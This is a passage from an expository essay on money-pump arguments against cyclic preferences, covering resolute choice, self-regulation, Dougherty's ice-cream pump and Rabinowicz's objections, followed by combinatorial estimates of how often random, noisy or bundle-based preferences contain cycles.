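With n goods the list has n offers, and the same backward reasoning still leads the agent to pay the fee. An agent with a long cycle is therefore as exploitable as one with a short cycle, although it has to think further ahead. However long the cycle is, the exploiter collects less in one run than the agent's margin for A over B.

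The table uses only five of the ten pairs, so the result holds even if the agent is indifferent between A and C or can't compare them. The longer pump is useful against an agent that doesn't rank every pair, because its preferences can contain a cycle of five with no shorter cycle inside it. In a tournament, where the agent strictly prefers one good in every pair, any long cycle comes with a cycle of three, so the exploiter could use the shorter list.

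### Sticking to a plan

These arguments assume that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point, an assumption *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability. Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in 1990, rejected it. A resolute agent picks a plan that leads to an outcome it finds acceptable and then carries the plan out, even if it would otherwise have chosen differently along the way.

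The case for resoluteness is strong in the upfront pump. Mr S. resolves to say no three times, does so, and keeps both A and his $25. He prefers this to the result of backward induction. It would be odd if rationality required him to reason in a way that left him worse off by his own standards.

But when the department head finally offers C for A, Mr S. has to refuse a post that he prefers, even though it is free and no further offers will follow. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that he would be choosing against his own preference, which already takes into account everything he cares about. The plan made sense in the morning because it was better than paying $25. By the last offer he no longer faces that payment, so following the plan only keeps him from the post he wants.

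A defender could say that by then Mr S. no longer wants C, because his commitment has changed what he judges worth choosing. Rabinowicz reads McClennen this way. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that if Mr S. has to give up his cyclic preferences to escape the pump, his escape counts against those preferences.

Another version says that the plan leaves the agent unable to deviate. According to the book, this is hard to believe of ordinary plans. Moreover, a way to bind oneself to a plan would be an extra option at the start, which the original problem didn't contain and to which an exploiter could attach a cost. Rabinowicz, who has his own doubts about resoluteness, rejects a similar complaint about extra options. In his view, a resolute agent must still decide at every step whether to carry on, so resoluteness adds no options.

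Mr S. might also care about keeping to his plans. Then he can prefer A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken, because these are different outcomes from plain A and plain C. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this irrational, because having once decided to do something is no reason to do it. Like the book's rule for telling outcomes apart, this reply depends on a judgement about what people may care about, and it seems weaker than the other replies. Plenty of sensible people dislike going back on a decision, and if Mr S. is one of them, he may not have a cycle that anyone can exploit.

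A resolute agent also needs an acceptable plan to stick to. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still find something worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if it can't. If the cycle is benign, Mr S. can aim for A, say, and get it, but if it's vicious, he has no outcome to aim for and so no plan. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that something is always worth choosing.

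### Regulating oneself

An agent can also try to avoid the fee without binding itself to a whole plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this self-regulation. Where possible, the agent avoids any choice that might lead by permissible steps to an outcome it wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. Mr S. would never pick A⁻ from a list that also contained A, so he refuses to pay the $25.

He then accepts the offer of B, since otherwise he would go on to take C. He has paid nothing, but he could have had A⁻, which he prefers to B. He has saved $25, but on the margins in the previous section he would pay up to $100 to exchange B for A. The proof by contradiction still applies to him, and this is the book's main reply. An agent that wants to regulate itself has to explain why it turned down A⁻ for something worse.

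The book also describes a pump that takes money from self-regulating agents. Mr S. now holds a ticket that will give him A, B or C with equal chances. The department head offers to take $10 and leave him with the ticket. If Mr S. refuses, the department head will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $20, the post that he prefers to the one he has drawn. Mr S. knows that he would accept, swapping A for C, B for A, or C for B. These swaps only shuffle the three posts, so refusing would leave him with the same chance of each post and $20 less, and he therefore pays the $10.

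Self-regulation does not protect him, because both courses lead to something worse than keeping the ticket for nothing, and he is only required to avoid such courses when he can. The pump also assumes that a ticket gets worse if every prize on it costs more, which is hard to dispute.

### Remembering what one turned down

Adrian Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, defends Schick and McClennen by arguing that an agent unable to remember the past and plan accordingly isn't capable of rational choice at all. But Mr S. can satisfy separability and still remember every offer he has had. Separability requires only that the past not affect his choice unless it bears on what he can still get.

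*On Money-Pump Arguments*, an online essay, rejects even that. It draws on updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned which situation it was in. For example, a man is stranded in a desert, and his only possible rescuer can tell whether he will pay once they reach town. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, because he has already been rescued. But the rescuer would have left him in the desert if he weren't going to pay.

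Thornley's rule from the previous section, never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down, also blocks the upfront pump. If Mr S. refuses to pay, he has turned down A⁻, so he may not take B, which is worse. Having turned down B, he may not take C, which is worse than B. He can foresee that refusing the fee leads to A, so he refuses and keeps his post and his money.

If offers can be repeated, the same rule can leave him with no permitted option. Suppose he swaps A for C and then refuses B. The department head offers B again. Mr S. may not take B, because it is worse than A, and he may not keep C, because it is worse than B. He could have avoided this trap by accepting C later, but a cycle makes such traps possible, and a rule that avoids them has to be more complicated.

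*Money-Pump Arguments* applies its reply about sunk costs even to the first offer of the upfront pump. Mr S. can predict that he won't end up with A, so he should treat A as already lost and compare A⁻ with B. But that prediction assumes that he will ignore his past refusals when the later offers come, which an agent with the rule denies. So the reply won't persuade anyone who rejects separability. A drawback of using memory is that the agent's preferences and present options no longer determine what it will do. At the last offer of the upfront pump, Mr S. refuses C in exchange for A, while a colleague with the same preferences who has just arrived and turned nothing down accepts.

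### Trades that don't depend on each other

Dougherty builds a pump that needs no backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. An ice-cream seller offers a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Because she starts with all three, refusing one trade doesn't prevent the others.

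Suppose she expects to accept the later two trades. If she refuses the first, she will have two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate, no strawberry and all her money. If she accepts it, she will have one pint of each flavor and less money. Accepting therefore gives her a pint of strawberry in place of a pint of vanilla and some money, and she prefers the strawberry. She faces the same choice whatever she does about the other trades, so accepting is better in every case. The same reasoning applies to each of the three trades, so she accepts them all and ends up with the ice cream she started with and less money.

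Dougherty points out two limits. First, Jones must prefer a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla however much of each she has. The pump fails against someone whose preferences form a cycle for single pints but not for two or more, and against Mr S., who can hold only one post. Second, Jones's choices must not affect each other. If refusing the first trade would make her refuse them all, and accepting it would make her accept them all, she should compare the two overall results and refuse. Dougherty thinks this is ruled out if her choices don't change her preferences and she acts only on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt this, because one choice might still damage her later reasoning. The section on agents that hold several goods covers whether Jones could judge the three trades as a single package.

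### A single choice among all three

In 2013, Gustafsson tried to do without a series of trades. He returned to the deadlock described in the previous section, in which Mr S. must take one of the three contracts and, whichever he takes, prefers another. Foresight and resolve don't help him, because he has no later choices to make.

Levy objects that preferences between pairs needn't carry over to a choice among three options. One reply is that choosing C over A and choosing C over B are the same outcome. Levy accepts that a rational agent may have to treat them alike, but argues that it could still regard C differently when both A and B are available, and so choose A without regret. If it doesn't, it could pick at random.

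Piper objects that a single choice can't reveal a cycle, because whatever Mr S. takes is, by that choice, what he most prefers. This objection depends on the theory that choices define preferences. Piper attributes that theory to Davidson and colleagues, but they treated choices as evidence of a lasting disposition, which Mr S. could have had before he saw the contracts. Levy's objection is more damaging, but it doesn't carry over easily to the upfront pump, where backward induction reduces every decision to a choice between two outcomes.

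### Exploitable, but irrational?

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the traditional argument combines. The first is that an exploiter can take money from an agent with cyclic preferences even if the agent has foresight. The second is that this makes the preferences irrational. Schick and McClennen denied the first claim. Rabinowicz accepts the first and rejects the second, and *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts both. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend only the first and leave the second open. Dougherty accepts both for agents like Jones. Levy thinks the pump arguments reveal no defect, while Piper regards cyclic preferences as inconsistent whether or not anyone exploits them.

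Rabinowicz's reason is that we judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its results, and cyclic preferences can have respectable grounds. He describes a hundred options compared in a hundred respects. Each option is worse than the next in ninety-nine respects, and the last is worse than the first in ninety-nine as well. Someone who prefers whichever option is better in a large majority of respects will therefore have cyclic preferences over all hundred options.

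He also gives a case in which an exploitable agent seems sensible. A woman fears that brainwashing tomorrow may make her too sceptical of some hypothesis. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that tomorrow she will put its probability at 50%, and that if she does, its real probability will be 75%. Today a bookmaker sells her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if her estimate tomorrow is 50%. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the hypothesis is true, but is refunded if her estimate tomorrow isn't 50%. If her estimate is 50%, she will be willing to sell the second bet back for $10, so she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. Otherwise she gets her $15 back and loses the $1 she paid for the first bet. She loses $1 either way, yet it seems reasonable for her not to trust an opinion she would hold after being brainwashed.

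Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since Mr S. doesn't expect his mind to deteriorate. So he adds another. A wife prefers y to x and x to z, and her husband prefers z to y. They own their goods jointly, and either can trade them. An exploiter who starts them off with x can sell the wife y, then the husband z, then the wife x again. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences or makes a foolish choice. Rabinowicz thinks one person at different times may be in a similar position. If so, self-control over time is good to have, but a person can be rational without it.

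The comparison with the couple works less well for cycles. The disagreement between husband and wife explains their loss, but Mr S.'s preferences stay the same all day, so only the preferences themselves are left to explain his. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes a related point. It grants that paying the $25 is a reasonable choice for someone with his preferences, and that he can't now make his later self refuse B and C, but it argues that he can't because his preferences are cyclic.

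The book needs two further principles to conclude that exploitable preferences are irrational. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that preferences that would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether one is rational shouldn't be a matter of luck. It therefore doesn't matter how rarely anyone meets an exploiter, and the book doesn't claim that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money. Someone who thinks, like Rabinowicz, that rationality applies to choices one at a time will not accept the first principle when the agent could avoid the payment only through a series of later choices.

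Critics have also argued that money-pump reasoning would count even ordinary, transitive preferences as irrational. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent with such preferences a dollar, then another, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it must give everything back and pay a fee. Each offer looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all loses money. *Money-Pump Arguments* answers that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would foresee that it was going to accept them all and end up paying, so it would refuse the first.

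Wherever the agent stops, though, it could have had one more dollar. The book therefore treats only a payment for something the agent could have kept as a sign of irrationality, not a missed gain. In a series of offers that Rabinowicz published in 2001, an agent with cyclic preferences passes up a bonus, which by the book's standard doesn't show that the agent is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz arrived at the upfront pump by replacing the missed bonus at the end with a fee at the start.

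## An agent whose preferences over many goods are drawn at random

Mr S.'s preferences are cyclic by stipulation. To see how common cycles are, we can instead draw an agent's preferences at random. The agent strictly prefers one good in each pair of n atomic goods, and a fair coin flip for each pair decides which. Every tournament is then equally likely, so the Probability that the agent's preferences have some property equals the share of tournaments with that property.

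### Counting the rankings

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n goods. The agent can prefer either good in each pair, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible tournaments. A transitive tournament is a ranking from best to worst. Any of the n goods can come first, any of the remaining n − 1 second, and so on, so n! of the tournaments are transitive.

| Goods | Pairs | Tournaments | Transitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
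| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 8 | 28 | 268,435,456 | 40,320 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Adding the goods one at a time shows why the share falls so fast. If the agent already ranks n goods consistently, a new good adds n comparisons, which can come out in 2^n ways. Only n + 1 of these fit the ranking, one for each place the new good could take. Each addition therefore multiplies the share by (n + 1)/2^n. The fourth good halves the share, and the tenth divides it by about 51.

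The share of tournaments that contain a cycle therefore tends to 1 as the number of goods grows. With only three goods, however, three in four agents rank the goods from best to worst without a cycle.

The 75% for three goods also appears as a volume. Suppose an agent chooses A over B on some days and B over A on others. We can describe it by its chance of choosing the first good in each of the three pairs, and these three numbers are the coordinates of a point in a cube. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, finds that the points consistent with a single ranking fill 0.75 of the cube. Cutting each side of the cube in half gives eight smaller cubes, one for each tournament on three goods, and six of those tournaments are rankings.

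### Short cycles and where they start

As claimed earlier, any tournament with a cycle of four or more goods also has a cycle of three. Suppose the longer cycle is A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ A₃ ≻ … ≻ A₁. If the agent prefers A₃ to A₁, then A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ A₃ ≻ A₁ is a cycle of three. If it prefers A₁ to A₃, leaving out A₂ gives a cycle with one good fewer. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

The expected number of three-step cycles among n goods is n(n−1)(n−2)/24, which is 30 for ten goods and 40,425 for a hundred. There are n(n−1)(n−2)/6 ways to pick three goods, and each triple has a one in four chance of forming a cycle. Multiplying the two gives the expected number, even though the triples overlap.

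Thirty cyclic triples is a lot, because ten goods can have at most 40. In a triple without a cycle, the agent prefers exactly one good to both of the others. A good that wins s of its comparisons is therefore the best good in s(s−1)/2 triples without a cycle. The total number of triples without a cycle is smallest when the wins are spread as evenly as possible. With ten goods, five have five wins and five have four, which gives 5 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 80 triples without a cycle. The other 40 of the 120 triples are cycles. Moon (1966), in *On Subtournaments of a Tournament*, credits Kendall and Babington Smith, and Szele, with finding this maximum for any number of goods.

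An exploiter also needs a cycle that the agent can enter from the good it already holds. If that good is X, he needs two other goods, Y and Z, such that the agent prefers Z to X, Y to Z and X to Y. He can then sell it Z for X, Y for Z and X for Y. With ten goods, there are 36 ways to choose the other two, and on average nine of them form a cycle with X.

The chance that X lies on no cycle is about 0.4%. This happens only if the agent prefers every good above X to every good below it, which almost always means that X is the best or the worst of the ten. Each of these has a chance of 1 in 512. If the agent holds the worst good, the exploiter can first sell the agent a better one that lies on a cycle. Holding the best good protects the agent, but the chance that any of the ten goods beats all the others is only 10/512, or about 2%.

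### Wanted trades from every good to every other

A tournament is strongly connected if the agent can get from any good to any other through a series of trades it wants. Otherwise, the goods split into two groups, and the agent prefers everything in one group to everything in the other. Moon and Moser (1962), in *Almost All Tournaments Are Irreducible*, calculated how often a random tournament is strongly connected.

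Let P(n) be the chance that a tournament on n goods is strongly connected. If it isn't, there is a unique smallest upper group, and that group must itself be strongly connected, or it would split again. A particular set of t goods forms this group if two things happen. The t goods are strongly connected among themselves, which has chance P(t), and they win all t(n−t) comparisons with the rest, which has chance 2^(−t(n−t)). Writing C(n,t) for the number of ways to choose t goods out of n, we get

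P(n) = 1 − [the sum, for t from 1 to n − 1, of C(n,t) × P(t) × 2^(−t(n−t))].

For four goods, the term for one good is 4 × 1 × 1/8 = 1/2. The term for two goods is zero, because two goods can't form a cycle. The term for three goods is 4 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/8. So P(4) = 1 − 5/8 = 37.5%. *Number of strongly connected labeled tournaments on n nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, lists the exact counts behind these chances as 2, 24, 544 and 22,320 for three to six goods.

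| Goods | Average number of three-step cycles | Chance that a given good lies on a cycle | Chance that the tournament is strongly connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 56% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 79% | 53% |
| 6 | 5 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 14 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 30 | 99.6% | 96% |
| 20 | 285 | over 99.999% | 99.99% |

Moon and Moser also proved that, for n ≥ 14 goods, the chance of a split differs from 2n/2^(n−1) by less than 1/2^(n−1). Here 2n/2^(n−1) is the average number of goods that either beat all the others or lose to all of them. So a split in a large random tournament nearly always separates a single good, at the top or the bottom, from all the rest.

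Moon proved that every good in a strongly connected tournament lies on a cycle of every length from 3 to n. The first step of the proof is to find a cycle of three through a given good X. Some goods must be above X (preferred to it) and some below, since wanted trades lead both out of X and into it. If the agent preferred every good above X to every good below it, no series of wanted trades could lead from the goods above X back to X. So the agent prefers some Y below X to some Z above X, which gives the cycle X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

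The cycle can then grow by one good at a time. If an outside good beats some members of the cycle and loses to others, it fits between two neighbours in the cycle. Otherwise, every outside good either beats the whole cycle or loses to the whole cycle. Strong connectedness then requires that W ≻ V for some W that loses to the whole cycle and some V that beats the whole cycle. Replacing any member of the cycle other than X with the pair W ≻ V makes the cycle one good longer and keeps X in it.

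Preferences can be this thoroughly connected with little disorder. Moon considers an agent whose preferences follow a ranking, except that it prefers the worst good to the best. With ten goods, 44 of the 45 pairs still fit the ranking, yet the tournament is strongly connected and every good lies on cycles of all lengths from 3 to 10. It has only eight three-step cycles, the fewest possible for ten strongly connected goods, and all eight use the one reversed pair. The agent could remove every cycle by changing its mind about that pair. An agent with thirty three-step cycles would usually have to change many more preferences.

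With many goods, the exploiter can also choose which good the agent ends up with. *Answer to Puzzle #26*, from a website on voting methods, gives a short argument due to S. B. Maurer. The chance that the agent wouldn't trade a given good X directly for another good Y is 1/2. The chance that the agent wouldn't go from X to Y through a given third good is 3/4. The chance that some good can't be reached from some other in at most two wanted trades is therefore at most n(n−1)/2 × (3/4)^(n−2), which is about 0.1% for fifty goods. An exploiter who wanted to get rid of a particular good could almost certainly sell it to such an agent in one or two trades, whatever the agent held.

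The same fact weakens the Uncovered-Choice Rule, one way out of the deadlock over Mr S.'s three contracts. Fey proves in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that in almost all large tournaments, neither this rule nor a stricter one called the Banks set eliminates any goods. Choosing the good with the most wins almost always narrows the choice, but Fey warns against reading much into that result, because the winner's lead is nearly always tiny compared with the number of goods.

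An agent could protect itself by trading only within a smaller collection of goods that it ranks consistently. It can always find one with at least log₂ n goods, which means at least seven out of a hundred. Some good always wins at least half of its comparisons, so the agent keeps that good, discards everything that beats it, and repeats the process with what remains. The largest collection it could hope for isn't much bigger. Moon gives the average number of consistently ranked sets of k goods as n(n−1)…(n−k+1) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2), which is less than 0.01 for fifteen goods out of a hundred. An agent with random preferences over a hundred goods would therefore nearly always have to give up trading in at least 86 of them to be safe in this way.

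### A third answer

So far the agent has strictly preferred one good in every pair. Now suppose it can also have no strict preference between two goods, either because it is indifferent or because it can't compare them. Each pair then has three possibilities, which we assume are equally likely, so there are 3^(n(n−1)/2) possible preference sets.

With three goods there are 27 sets of preferences, and two are strict cycles, so 25/27 contain no strict cycle. The share without a strict cycle is 543/729 for four goods and 29,281/59,049 for five. These counts come from OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*. The table also gives the share of sets whose strict preferences are transitive, using counts from OEIS's *Number of partially ordered sets ("posets") with n labeled elements*, and the share that are strongly connected, using Howroyd's (2022) counts in *Number of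 strongly connected oriented graphs on n labeled nodes*.

| Goods | No strict cycle | Strict preferences transitive | Strongly connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.6% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 30.0% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 49.6% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| 6 | 26.4% | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 2 in a billion | 59.4% |

With the third answer allowed, the share of preference sets without a strict cycle still goes to 0 as n grows, but more slowly. Every set without a strict cycle can be produced by ranking the goods and deleting some of the ranking's preferences. There are n! rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) ways to delete preferences from each, out of 3^(n(n−1)/2) possible preference sets, so the share without a cycle is at most n! × (2/3)^(n(n−1)/2). This bound goes to 0 because the exponent grows roughly with the square of n, which makes the power of 2/3 shrink faster than n! grows.

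The sets in the first column but not the second have no strict cycle but violate transitivity. With three goods there are six, all of the form A ≻ B and B ≻ C with no strict preference between A and C. An exploiter needs the bonuses or lotteries described earlier to take money from agents with these preferences. If the third answer always means indifference, only 13 of the 27 sets are fully transitive.

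Giving the three answers equal chances is as arbitrary as tossing a coin. An agent might instead have a strict preference in only one pair in ten, with either direction equally likely. A given triple then forms a cycle with probability 0.1³/4, or one in 4,000. Ten goods would have 0.03 three-step cycles on average, but a hundred would still have about 40. Longer cycles can now also occur without a three-step cycle among their goods, because the argument for shortening a cycle relies on a strict preference between A₁ and A₃.

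### Choices from larger menus

Suppose an agent picks one good at random from every possible menu of two or more goods. With three goods there are three menus of two and one menu of three, so its choices can come out in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. In six of these, or 25%, the agent always picks the best good available according to a single ranking, compared with 75% when it chooses only from pairs. With four goods the share is 24 out of 20,736, or about 0.1%, and with five it is about four in ten billion.

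Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, ask how many rankings it takes to explain such choices if the agent may use different rankings for different menus. One of their examples is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain this, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner might take frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the chef can cook steak well.

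For N goods, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain an agent's choices. Let b be the agent's choice from the full menu. For each other good a, write down a ranking with a first and b second. If the agent picks a from some menu, the ranking with a first explains it. If it picks b from a smaller menu, a ranking that puts a missing good first explains it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice functions that need all N − 1 rankings tends to 1 as N grows. With a hundred goods that is 99 rankings, while an agent that always takes the second-best good on the menu needs only seven.

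These agents are no safer from the money pump, because the exploiter offers them two goods at a time and their choices from pairs still form a random tournament.

*Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) extends the result to looser models of choice, which allow for limited attention or simple rules of thumb. Most of these models have a property that, if it holds for a collection of goods, also holds for any smaller collection within it. Such a property becomes rare in large collections if some small pattern violates it, because random choices over a large collection nearly always contain that pattern. Transitivity is one such property, and a cycle of three goods violates it.

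Many other regularities are just as rare as transitivity when choices are made at random. Giarlotta and colleagues see this rarity as useful, because a model that fits only a tiny share of possible choices is easy to test and is informative when someone's choices do fit.

### A ranking with some mistakes

One objection to these counts, raised earlier, is that nobody's preferences are decided by coin flips. Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, criticize earlier mathematical work on the same grounds, noting that stronger teams tend to beat weaker ones.

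We can meet part of the objection by giving the agent a true ranking and letting it misjudge each pair, independently, with probability p. The earlier example of three goods, with p at 10%, gave a 9% chance of a cycle. In general that chance is p(1−p)² for a cycle in one direction plus p²(1−p) for the other, which makes p(1−p), so the expected number of three-step cycles is

p(1−p) × n(n−1)(n−2)/6.

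With p = 1/2 this is the earlier formula for coin flips. With a hundred goods and p = 1%, it is about 1,600.

That average can be misleading, because one mistake can create many cycles. If an agent misjudges only one pair, it gets one cycle of three for each good ranked between the two, so misjudging neighbours just swaps them and leaves the ranking consistent. A careful agent with a hundred goods makes about 50 mistakes among its 4,950 pairs, and on average about 33 goods lie between the two goods in a pair. This accounts for nearly all of the 1,600 cycles.

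Whether the agent has a cycle depends mainly on whether it makes a mistake about two goods that aren't neighbours. There are (n−1)(n−2)/2 such pairs, so when p is small, the chance of no cycle is close to (1−p)^((n−1)(n−2)/2).

| Goods | Average number of three-step cycles at p = 1% | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 30% |
| 20 | 11 | 82% |
| 100 | about 1,600 | almost 100% |

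An agent that is 99% reliable is thus more likely than not to have a cycle once it compares fourteen goods. To have an even chance of avoiding cycles with a hundred goods, it could misjudge only about one pair in 7,000. The error rate has to fall with the square of the number of goods because the number of pairs grows at that rate.

The mistakes must also last, because the exploiter might not get the same trade again if the agent would correct a misjudgement on a second look. Every cycle includes at least one misjudged pair, so our agent with a hundred goods could remove all its cycles by correcting about 50 judgements, if it knew which ones.

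### How much reliability prevents strong connectedness

Connecting every good with every other takes more mistakes. Saile and Suksompong report a 1996 result by Łuczak, Ruciński and Gruszka for an error rate that shrinks as goods are added, so that p = c/n with c fixed. The chance that the tournament is strongly connected then tends to (1 − e^(−c))². The formula is a square because two things must happen. The best good must lose at least one comparison, or the agent would never trade it away, and the chance of this is about 1 − e^(−c). The worst good must win at least one, which has the same chance. If both happen, the goods in between are almost certain to be connected too.

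For c = 1 the limit is about 40%, and Saile and Suksompong got the same figure when they simulated 10,000 random tournaments of each size. An agent with a hundred goods and a 1% error rate is close to this case. It almost certainly has cycles, but there is about a 60% chance that they don't connect all its goods. There is about a 37% chance that it ranks the best good above all the others, in which case it can hold that good and refuse every swap.

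Their main theorem assumes neither a single error rate nor a true ranking. Each pair of goods has its own probability, which can favour either good but must lie between p and 1 − p, and the pairs must be independent. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of goods, n, grows, the chance that the tournament is strongly connected still tends to 1. With a hundred goods and every probability between 20% and 80%, their proof puts the chance that it is not strongly connected below 1.5%.

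The threshold can't be lowered, because if there is a true ranking and the agent misjudges each pair with probability at most c/n, the best good still beats all the others with probability of about e^(−c) or more, however many goods there are. An agent with random errors has a reasonable chance of a settled favourite among a thousand goods only if its error rate is around one in a thousand or lower, at least in comparisons involving its best good.

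In practice, people are more likely to confuse two similar goods than the best and the worst. Saile and Suksompong simulate this with a "gap model", where the chance of a correct judgement rises steadily with the distance between the two goods in the ranking. At one setting, the chance rises from about 50% for neighbours to 100% for the best and the worst. The simulated tournaments still became strongly connected as the number of goods grew, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

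That result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model is very noisy. The agent misjudges a quarter of the pairs of goods that are half the ranking apart. With many goods, about 19% of triples form cycles, not far below the 25% for coin flips. Saile and Suksompong also cite Brandt and Seedig, who tested eleven rules for choosing from a tournament on more realistic models and on real data. Most of the rules narrowed the choice much more than the results for coin flips would suggest.

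### Preferences that come from a common score

All these models treat the pairs as independent, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. A stamp dealer who assigns a value to each of a hundred stamps, and always prefers the one she values more, has no cycles even if her values are wrong enough that she misjudges one pair in ten. If she instead misjudged each pair independently with probability one in ten, she would have about 14,600 three-step cycles on average.

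The two agents make mistakes equally often, but the dealer's mistakes are linked because they come from the one value she gave each stamp. So we can't infer how many cycles an agent has from its error rate alone. We also need to know whether it misjudges individual goods or pairs of goods. If the dealer forgot her valuations and appraised both stamps afresh for every comparison, her errors would be independent and cycles could return, mostly among stamps of similar value.

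Limited memory is a reason to expect an agent to use something like a score when there are many goods. Random preferences over a hundred goods have no pattern to exploit, so the agent would have to store 4,950 separate answers, one for each pair. A ranking of the same goods takes the equivalent of about 525 yes-or-no answers. An agent that can't store a typical tournament over many goods must use some shorter rule, and a score is an obvious one. Fey similarly suggests that most large tournaments are inconsistent with the assumption that voters prefer policies close to their own position.

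But a short rule needn't give each good a score. If 101 goods are arranged in a circle and the agent prefers each one to the next 50 clockwise, its preferences contain 42,925 three-step cycles. That is the most that 101 goods can have, and slightly more than the average when coin flips decide the preferences.

Counting cannot settle how much weight each kind of rule deserves. The uniform count is at least well defined, because a fixed number of goods allows only finitely many tournaments. *Most minds are irrational*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, attempts a broader count over possible minds and finds that it is not well defined. In the post's most general case, minds are programs, and a program that always finishes is rational if we take its output to be its goal. The post concedes that the fraction of programs that always finish is uncomputable.

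## An agent that can hold several goods at once

Mr S. can hold only one post at a time, and the random preferences in the last section compare single goods. But a stamp collector can own one stamp, several or none, and whether she wants a trade may depend on which stamps she already has. She compares bundles, meaning several goods held together and valued as a whole.

With n goods there are 2^n bundles, including the empty one, because each good is either in the bundle or out of it. Three goods make eight bundles, which form 28 pairs. If a fair coin flip decides the preference in each pair, the chance that the preferences form a ranking is 8!/2^28, or about 0.015%. The chance is 75% when the agent compares only the three single goods.

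### When more is better

Coin flips produce some absurd preferences, such as paying to be rid of a perfectly good stamp. To exclude these, suppose that the agent always prefers a bundle to any part of it. This fixes 3^n − 2^n comparisons. (Each good is in both bundles, in the larger one only, or in neither, which gives 3^n cases, and in 2^n of them the two bundles are the same.)

For three goods, the rule settles 19 of the 28 comparisons. The other nine compare one good with another, one pair with another, or a single good with the other two together. The number of possible preference sets therefore falls from 2^28, about 268 million, to 2^9 = 512, and 48 of these are rankings. If the single goods are ordered A, B, C from best to worst, only A can beat a pair, and the only pair it can beat is B and C. If it does, two rankings are possible. If it doesn't, the three pairs can come in any of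 six orders. Each of the six ways to order the single goods therefore allows eight rankings, for a total of 48.

| Goods | Bundles | Share of rankings, single goods only | All bundles, no restriction | All bundles, more is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 75% | 0.015% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 37.5% | about 2 in 10²³ | about 5 in 100 billion |

The "more is better" rule helps a great deal with three goods, but the share of agents that rank all their bundles still goes to 0 as the number of goods grows. No single good contains another, so a coin flip still decides every comparison between single goods. An agent that ranks all its bundles must also rank its single goods, and the last section showed that this is rare when there are many goods.

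Some of the new cycles mix bundles of different sizes. Suppose the collector prefers B to A, A to the pair B and C, and that pair to B alone. Starting with B and C, she pays to swap them for A, pays again to swap A for B, and then pays to buy C. She ends up with the same two stamps, even though her preferences among single stamps contain no cycle.

### Two stamps out of three

A cycle over single goods is harder to exploit when the agent can own all of them at once. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and would like to own all three. Once she does, a dealer has nothing to offer her if she has no use for duplicates. In Dougherty's ice-cream pump, Jones had all three flavours and still lost money, but only because she wanted a second pint and the seller had more of each flavour.

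So the dealer has to keep one stamp back. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward describes a collector who owns stamps A and B while the dealer has C.

| Trade | Collector's album | Dealer's stamp | Cash at $1 a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A, B | C | $0 |
| C for A | B, C | A | −$1 |
| A for B | A, C | B | −$2 |
| B for C | A, B | C | −$3 |

The dealer must always swap stamps rather than sell them, because the pump would stop once the collector had all three. She would pay at least as much to buy the third stamp as to swap for it, since she would also keep the old one. If the third stamp were worth $20 to her on top of the other two, the dealer would need seven laps at $3 each before swapping earned him more than selling. A rival dealer with a spare copy of the stamp she lacks could stop the pump at any time by selling it to her.

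The table also assumes that the collector's preferences between single stamps still hold when she has another stamp in her album. When she swaps B for A, she already has C, so her choice depends on whether she prefers A and C together to B and C together. If A and C are nearly the same design, she might prefer A to B on their own but still want B next to C. She would then pay for the first swap and refuse the second. The dealer would have one dollar, and she would have an album that she prefers to her old one.

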